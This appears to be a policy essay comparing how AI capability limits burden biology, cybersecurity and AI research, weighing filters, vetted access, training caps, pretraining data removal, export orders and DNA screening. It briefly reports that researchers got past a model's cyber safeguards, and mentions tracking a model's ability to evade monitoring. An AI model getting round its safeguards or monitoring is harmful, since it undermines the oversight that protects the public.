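Cyber thresholds have burdened developers with more than blocked requests. When OpenAI decided on 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, it paused internal uses of the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. In June, fears about the strength of Fable's safeguards had led to a far wider interruption. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, so Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. Customers lost the model for all uses, including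 those unrelated to security, until the government lifted the restriction.

### Access for defenders

Anthropic gave vetted organisations access for cybersecurity work before it released a model of this strength to the public. In April, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that protect critical software. They had time to find and repair flaws before attackers could get a similar model.

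Other security teams could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first reduced safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that the programme would expand to Mythos. By November, organisations could use the programme to apply for Mythos 5.2. Many security firms therefore waited longer for direct access to a Mythos model than the first biologists in Anthropic's life sciences programme did.

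They had an alternative that biologists lacked. Since August, a product called Claude Security has used Mythos to scan customers' code and return flaws with suggested repairs. Customers never give Mythos instructions directly, so they can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic offers this to every company on its Enterprise plan, including those that haven't passed the cyber checks. It is also working with security companies to put Mythos inside their products, and has set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software.

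Selling results instead of access makes a cyber limit much less burdensome, because customers can benefit from a restricted ability without passing a check. This would be harder in drug discovery. A software fix mainly protects the people who use the program, though attackers can sometimes learn from the fix. A new molecule may help or harm depending on what it does in the body, and the company that ordered it would need all the details. A service could still return safety predictions for a customer's own compounds, but it would have to check that the customer wasn't looking for the most harmful one.

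### The three fields side by side

The fields differ in ways that affect how much a limit hinders legitimate work and how much protection it provides. The entries in this table are judgements, because nobody has counted the legitimate users in each field or measured how well vetting works.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills shared by safe and dangerous work | Laboratory troubleshooting, molecular design and scientific judgement | Reading, testing and repairing code | Programming, running experiments and judging results |
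| Legitimate users | Fewest: mainly scientists and drug companies for advanced work | Many: security specialists, and anyone who maintains software | Few for frontier models, many for ordinary machine learning |
| Ease of vetting | Moderate: institutions have records, but small laboratories struggle and state programmes may pass | Mixed: companies are easy to check, independent researchers and volunteers are harder | Easy to identify frontier developers, but identity doesn't remove the danger |
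| Defensive value of open access | Real but slow, because vaccines and treatments need testing | High, because defenders can find and repair flaws quickly | Uncertain, because the same help speeds up safety research and more powerful models |
| Physical steps between output and harm | Many, including materials, equipment and laboratory work | Few or none, because a model can act on computers directly | Few, but frontier research needs large data centres |

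Vetting customers is least useful for AI research. In biology, a respected drug company is a safer customer than a stranger. But the organisations best able to automate AI research are the leading developers, and the danger comes partly from what they might build if their plans succeeded, so confirming that a customer is a leading developer does not reduce that danger.

Open access has the clearest defensive value in cybersecurity. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla said that Mythos 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as Mythos 5.1 on vulnerability discovery metrics in scans of Firefox. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. A limit that kept this ability from defenders would reduce public protection somewhat, as well as revenue.

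Google's security recommendations similarly treat the fields differently. Google thinks automated defence and changes in behaviour could reduce the harm from a stolen model with dangerous cyber abilities, so very strict security is probably not justified. It describes defences against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as difficult to build. A limit on biology therefore gives up less defensive value, and an attack that gets past it may be harder to stop. This is a better argument for treating the fields differently than the claim that harmful cyber skills can't be separated from useful ones.

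### A share of the work and a share of the revenue

Critics of the claim that limits on biology are less disruptive than limits on cyber can point to the current filters. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research, but in cyber it blocks only high-risk tasks such as penetration testing and exploit development. A programmer can use it all day without interruption, while a biologist may be unable to use it for the main part of the job. The biological limit therefore seems to disrupt a much larger share of its field's work.

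The opposite can be true for a developer's revenue, because software brings in so much more than biology. The middle case in the earlier estimate assumed that biology brings in 3% of Anthropic's revenue and that a filter blocks 30% of that work, which would affect 0.9% of total revenue before vetting restored any of it. If software brought in half of revenue, a cyber filter would affect the same amount by blocking only 1.8% of software work. Even if software's share were only the 18% that came from Claude Code in February, the filter would have to block just 5%.

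As a rough estimate from Pogorelec's figures, the cybersecurity filter intervenes more often than the biology filter. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, biology blocks fell by 40%, cybersecurity blocks by 60%, and total blocks by about 55%. If nearly all the blocks were for biology or cybersecurity, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity. Out of every 100 blocks, 75 would have been for cybersecurity and 25 for biology, falling to 30 and 15 after the change.

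On that estimate, the cyber filter intervenes two to three times as often as the biology filter, even though it blocks a smaller share of its field. The figures are rounded, count requests rather than money, and exclude biologists who have stopped trying to use Fable. But they are the best public sign that cyber limits affect more of Anthropic's total business.

The result also depends on how broadly the field is defined. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* reports that in one researcher's early tests, Fable passed even ordinary defensive work, such as responding to an attack, to the weaker model. Penetration testers are a small part of the software industry, just as virologists are a small part of biology, and a strict filter can make the model nearly useless to either group. The difference is that the biology filter also affects many drug chemists whose work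 has nothing to do with viruses.

This weakens the contrast claim as a statement about existing safeguards. Better filters could change the comparison in either direction. By late 2026, Anthropic had gone further in separating exploits from ordinary programming than in separating weapons from drug research.

### Why biological danger is harder to see

SecureBio explains the broader biological filter by arguing that biological risk is harder to observe, measure and understand than cyber risk. In cybersecurity, a model can find a flaw, write the exploit and run it on a computer, so testers can watch the whole attack in a controlled setting. Several of Anthropic's cyber tests work this way, with software confirming whether the exploit succeeded.

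A biological test can't safely go that far. Someone would have to obtain materials, use equipment and do the laboratory work to find out whether a model's answer was dangerous. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous ability in biology to emerge gradually, as models help people with more of the work, with no single clear threshold. It notes that specialists had warned for years about the steps by which models would become useful for cyberattacks, but thinks that in biology policymakers may be surprised even by what should count as dangerous.

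SecureBio develops biological tests and wants governments to encourage independent testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But its account of the difficulty fits the evidence from developers, who have imposed wider biological safeguards on models they believe are below the expert threshold.

The physical steps in a biological attack also give society more chances to stop it. A company that sells DNA can refuse an order, and an attacker can fail in the laboratory. A successful cyberattack may need neither a supplier nor a laboratory, which is a reason to rely more on limits in the model itself to prevent one. However, a pathogen can reproduce and spread without further action by the attacker. Cyberattacks can spread too, but defenders can often repair software within days.

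SecureBio describes the American government's reaction to Fable as improvised, even though cyber ability is easier to measure, so clear evidence doesn't guarantee a careful response. Still, better measurement would probably help drug companies more than software companies. Anthropic can let Fable find flaws while blocking exploits partly because it can test the two abilities separately. Until developers can tell small improvements in laboratory help from dangerous uplift, they are likely to restrict both, and much of the burden will fall on legitimate biologists.

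## What an international limit on biological capability would restrict

Under an international agreement to limit AI's biological capability, governments could cap the training of general models, keep dangerous data out of training, control who uses a finished model, or police physical steps towards a weapon, such as buying synthetic DNA. The table gives judgements of what drug discovery would lose under each option and what a government would have to open to outsiders.

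| Form of limit | What drug discovery would lose | What a government would have to let others inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on general training | Later improvements in every use of general models, from paperwork to new ideas | Data centres, training records and perhaps unfinished models |
| Removal of dangerous data | Some ability to study viruses, mainly in vaccine and antiviral research | Training data, and laboratories that produce new data on pathogens |
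| Controls on release and access | Time and paperwork for vetted companies, and the strongest models for those that fail the checks | Test results, safeguards and records of who has access |
| Controls on physical steps | Short delays on a small share of orders | Suppliers' screening systems and some customer records |

### Why a cap on training can't single out biology

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that perplexity would be the shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a large collection of text. At each position in a text, researchers take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of −ln(*p*) is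 the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's leaders want developers to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

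These proposals don't target biology, and a general cap would do little to hold back biological ability, because a model can improve a lot at biology with little change in its overall loss. Suppose biology makes up 2% of the text that researchers use to measure loss, and a new model's loss on biology falls from 2.0 to 1.5 while its loss on everything else stays at 2.0. The overall loss falls only to 1.99, and perplexity from 7.39 to 7.32. To prevent that improvement with a general cap, regulators would have to stop progress on the other 98% of the text as well.

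An international limit could be based on a model's loss on biological text alone, but better general reasoning would still help a model with biology. GPT-5.5 Pro, which had no extra biology training, did better at virology troubleshooting than the model OpenAI had trained for life scientists.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One, he writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, while o3 scored 149. A falling limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before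 o3, even though o3 was the more capable model.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, although their overall scores were 127 and 149. A cap on loss that allowed GPT-4o would probably have allowed o3 too. This could have serious consequences for biology, because o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own fields.

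Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flaws in reinforcement learning contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, none of which is specific to biology either.

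Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki acknowledged some of the difficulties, including the weak connection between perplexity and evaluations that people can act on. Nobody can say at what perplexity a model crosses the novice threshold. Larsen and colleagues want to slow general AI progress, so they still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing AI down. But if the only aim is to prevent biological weapons, the limit would hold back a great deal of unrelated AI progress.

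A training cap based on predicting text would let drug companies keep their existing models, and it wouldn't apply to a system such as IsoDDE. The companies would lose later gains in all their other uses of AI, including those that involve no dangerous biology, such as the manufacturing paperwork that Enveda gave to Claude. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, a biological filter affected 0.45% of Anthropic's revenue, whereas a cap on training would restrict the improvement of nearly everything Anthropic sells.

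Inspectors would need to measure the loss of every developer's models on the same text, before reinforcement learning. Kaplan says developers rarely share even their own loss figures. Inspectors could more easily check the number of computing operations, the measure used in the revoked American rule of 2023, from chips and data centre records. Both methods would expose far more of AI companies' secrets than of drug companies'.

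### Removing dangerous data before training

Data removal is more selective. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data from which an automated filter had removed documents related to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

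The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. That is impressive for such an inexpensive step. But vaccine research is related to dangerous biology, and general tests of knowledge and reasoning don't show whether a model has become less useful to a vaccine laboratory. The models were also far smaller than those drug companies now use.

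Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Their filter removed about a third of a model's advantage over guessing on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the model kept its useful abilities. The two experiments used different models, filters and questions, so their results don't show how much danger filters can remove in general.

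Some developers of biological design tools have tried the same approach. Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as a result, Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how genetic changes affect viruses that infect humans. ESM3 also did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers left out viral proteins.

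Evo 2 kept many abilities that matter for medicine. Its developers showed that it could predict which changes in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are harmful. A company that studies cancer or blood pressure may therefore lose very little from the exclusion. A vaccine company could lose a lot, because it wants to know how changes in a virus affect immunity. There is no good public estimate of how much useful ability Evo 2 lost because of the exclusion.

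Removal may be partly reversible, although O'Brien and colleagues found it harder to undo than safeguards that developers add after training.

Much of the relevant data is already public, so Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to concentrate on new data about pathogens. Their proposal has five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers data that could teach a model how viruses with pandemic potential become more dangerous. More than 100 researchers endorsed some form of data control at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

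At the lower restricted levels, researchers would mainly face identity checks and logging. At the two highest levels, they would run their own software on the data in a secure computing environment, and only results that had passed a safety check could leave. They also could not export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. A vaccine company could still do the research, but it might not be able to take the resulting model back to its own computers.

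Unlike many American research rules, these would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues know that such systems can be slow. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health sometimes take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and applicants often cannot appeal. The proposal therefore calls for guaranteed deadlines, independent appeals and public money for a secure platform that small laboratories could use. It would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly can then save many lives.

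The scheme depends on the assumption, not yet fully tested, that data from experiments on how viruses behave is especially important for dangerous abilities. Some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If large amounts of ordinary sequence data are enough to produce dangerous abilities, governments would have to restrict much more data or accept less protection.

International participation matters more here than for most limits. Anyone can copy a dataset once a laboratory publishes it, so one country outside the agreement could undo the restriction for everyone. Bloomfield and colleagues think the framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Those countries would have to show one another what their laboratories were measuring, and perhaps what data their AI developers were using.

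### Controls on release and access

A limit that applies at release lets a developer train a model freely but restricts who can use its dangerous abilities. What drug companies would lose depends mainly on how well the vetting of users works.

The European Union has a version of this that covers 27 countries. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories of its safety chapter to assess four kinds of risk from their most capable models: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. CBRN risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for attackers and significantly increasing the harm they could do, which are the two dangers Sandbrink distinguished.

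Under the code, developers define their own levels of risk, with no fixed limit on a model's biological ability. They test their models, usually bring in outside evaluators and report to the EU's AI Office. They may release a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. A drug company could therefore keep a very capable model if the model's developer had good enough safeguards. Inspection is also fairly narrow, because the reports concern the model and its safeguards. The Act lets the European Commission demand documents and evaluate models itself, but none of this requires a drug company to disclose its molecules.

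In its safety policy, Anthropic goes further and recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Countries should use similar standards of evidence so that developers don't benefit from the weakest rules. Wide participation could also save developers money, because at the expert threshold, the security Anthropic considers necessary depends partly on which powerful attackers remain outside a credible agreement.

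American export controls have already imposed a much cruder access limit. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a US order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic, which had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, responded by withdrawing both models worldwide. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

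The reason was cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic found in tests that less capable models could identify the same flaws. It trained a new classifier against the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, with a filter that interrupted more harmless programming than before.

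Scientists lost access to Fable along with everyone else, so those who used it for programming or statistics had to switch models for almost three weeks. The order harmed biology less than other fields because Fable was already sending most biology requests to Opus 4.8, which remained available. Mythos 5 had gone only to a small group working on cyber defence. Claude Science, which launched as the controls ended, also ran on existing models such as Opus 4.8 (HLTH, *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

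A similar order would do more harm once drug companies depended on the restricted model. Novo Nordisk is Danish, Novartis is Swiss, and large American drug companies employ many foreign scientists. Nationality is also a very poor guide to whether a scientist is dangerous.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argues that the standard behind the directive would stop nearly all new releases if applied across the industry. Anthropic had a commercial interest in restoring access to its product, and a government that fears an attack may have good reason to act before it can explain itself. Still, drug companies would find it hard to build a research programme around a model they could lose access to in an evening.

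### Controls on physical steps

Screening DNA orders would interfere least with drug discovery. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of known threats and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group thought to represent about 80% of the market, already promise to do both.

Drug companies order a lot of DNA for antibodies, enzymes and gene therapies, but few of these orders resemble a known threat. If a company placed 10,000 orders a year and reviewers delayed one in 200 by two days, 50 orders would arrive late. The company could still use any AI model for all its work.

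The law has moved slowly. A 2024 American framework required scientists with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it didn't bind suppliers whose customers had no such funding. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a 2023 bill that would have covered suppliers generally, expired without a vote in either chamber of Congress. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening across the EU.

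An agreement on screening would require countries to let others audit their suppliers, perhaps by placing test orders. That needn't expose pharmaceutical secrets. SecureDNA, a non-profit, offers a system that encrypts each order, so SecureDNA can check the sequence without seeing it.

Screening also protects against attackers who don't use AI. But it is better at recognising known threats than new ones, so it addresses the danger behind the novice threshold better than the danger behind the expert threshold. It does nothing about chemical weapons. Governments that relied on screening alone would be assuming that an attacker would have to buy DNA from a supplier that screens.

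### Can a ban on purpose become a ban on capability?

Most countries have already agreed to a limit on biology. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types or in quantities that peaceful purposes can't justify. The ban depends on purpose rather than on a list of organisms or techniques, so a laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon. Members also commit to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful use.

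This ban costs drug companies almost nothing, because it doesn't overlap commercially with lawful medicine. It has no verification system. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or one of its allies may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, then secretly violated it by running an enormous weapons programme.

A model has no purpose of its own, so a limit on models can't copy this rule directly. Banning a dual-use ability outright would also ban peaceful research, contrary to the Convention's promise of scientific exchange, while banning only harmful use would add little to the existing treaty.

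The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more promising template. It bans all toxic chemicals intended for weapons, and it also requires companies to report certain listed chemicals, and sometimes to accept inspections, even when they use them peacefully. An AI agreement could likewise list abilities that require safeguards whatever the model's intended use, without prohibiting them. For example, a model that was very good at virology troubleshooting might be legal only if its developer vetted the people who could use that ability.

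The comparison with chemical limits has a serious weakness, because inspectors can weigh a chemical to check it against a limit, while developers still rely on a few experts' opinions to judge whether a model has crossed the expert threshold. Countries would have to agree on tests before they could agree on whether someone had broken the rules. The novice threshold would be easier to write into a treaty, since developers largely agree on its wording and it concerns known weapons.

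Governments might not need a new treaty to start limiting biological capability. The Biological Weapons Convention already requires each member to prevent anyone on its territory from developing biological weapons. A country could cite that duty when it requires safeguards on AI models or screening of DNA orders, though the Convention does not specify how strict those measures should be.

### Sovereignty and inspection

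Supporters of a narrow biological limit can argue that countries would give up very little, because almost all of them have already renounced biological weapons. A cap on general AI, by contrast, would require a country to slow its economy and perhaps its armed forces. Even governments that dislike AI regulation may accept more checks on weapons. President Trump, who revoked the American reporting rule, told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system.

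The Convention's own history is less encouraging. Its members spent more than six years negotiating inspections, until the United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001. American officials said it was unlikely to catch cheats and would endanger national security and confidential business information. Drug companies had worried that inspectors might learn about unpublished products or manufacturing methods. An inspector who examined a company's AI models and private data might learn even more.

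Inspections can be designed to protect some secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what inspectors see. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could run agreed tests on a model at the developer's premises and take away only the scores. But they would have to trust that the developer had given them the right model and that the scores reflected its full capability.

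Countries without leading laboratories have a different objection. Many developing countries have long complained that export controls on biological equipment conflict with the Convention's promise of scientific exchange. Access controls on AI could draw the same complaint, because American companies own many of the strongest models and the American government has helped decide who gets Mythos. Poorer countries might have to ask a foreign company for permission to study their own diseases with these models, even if they accepted the same limit as everyone else.

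Controls on pathogen data could deepen this resentment. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with the World Health Organization because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. A country in that position might refuse to send its data to a secure platform abroad. It would have more reason to agree if the treaty guaranteed its scientists access to the platform and its patients a share of the resulting medicines.

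Narrow limits affect less of the economy but can be harder to inspect. Inspectors could check a cap on training by examining data centres, without seeing any biological work, but the cap would hold back AI across the whole economy. Limiting data or biological capability would leave most of the economy alone, but would require close inspection of the laboratories and models that drug companies most want to keep private. DNA screening largely avoids both problems, so it is the easiest place for countries to start, though it can't replace limits on models that might help design new weapons.
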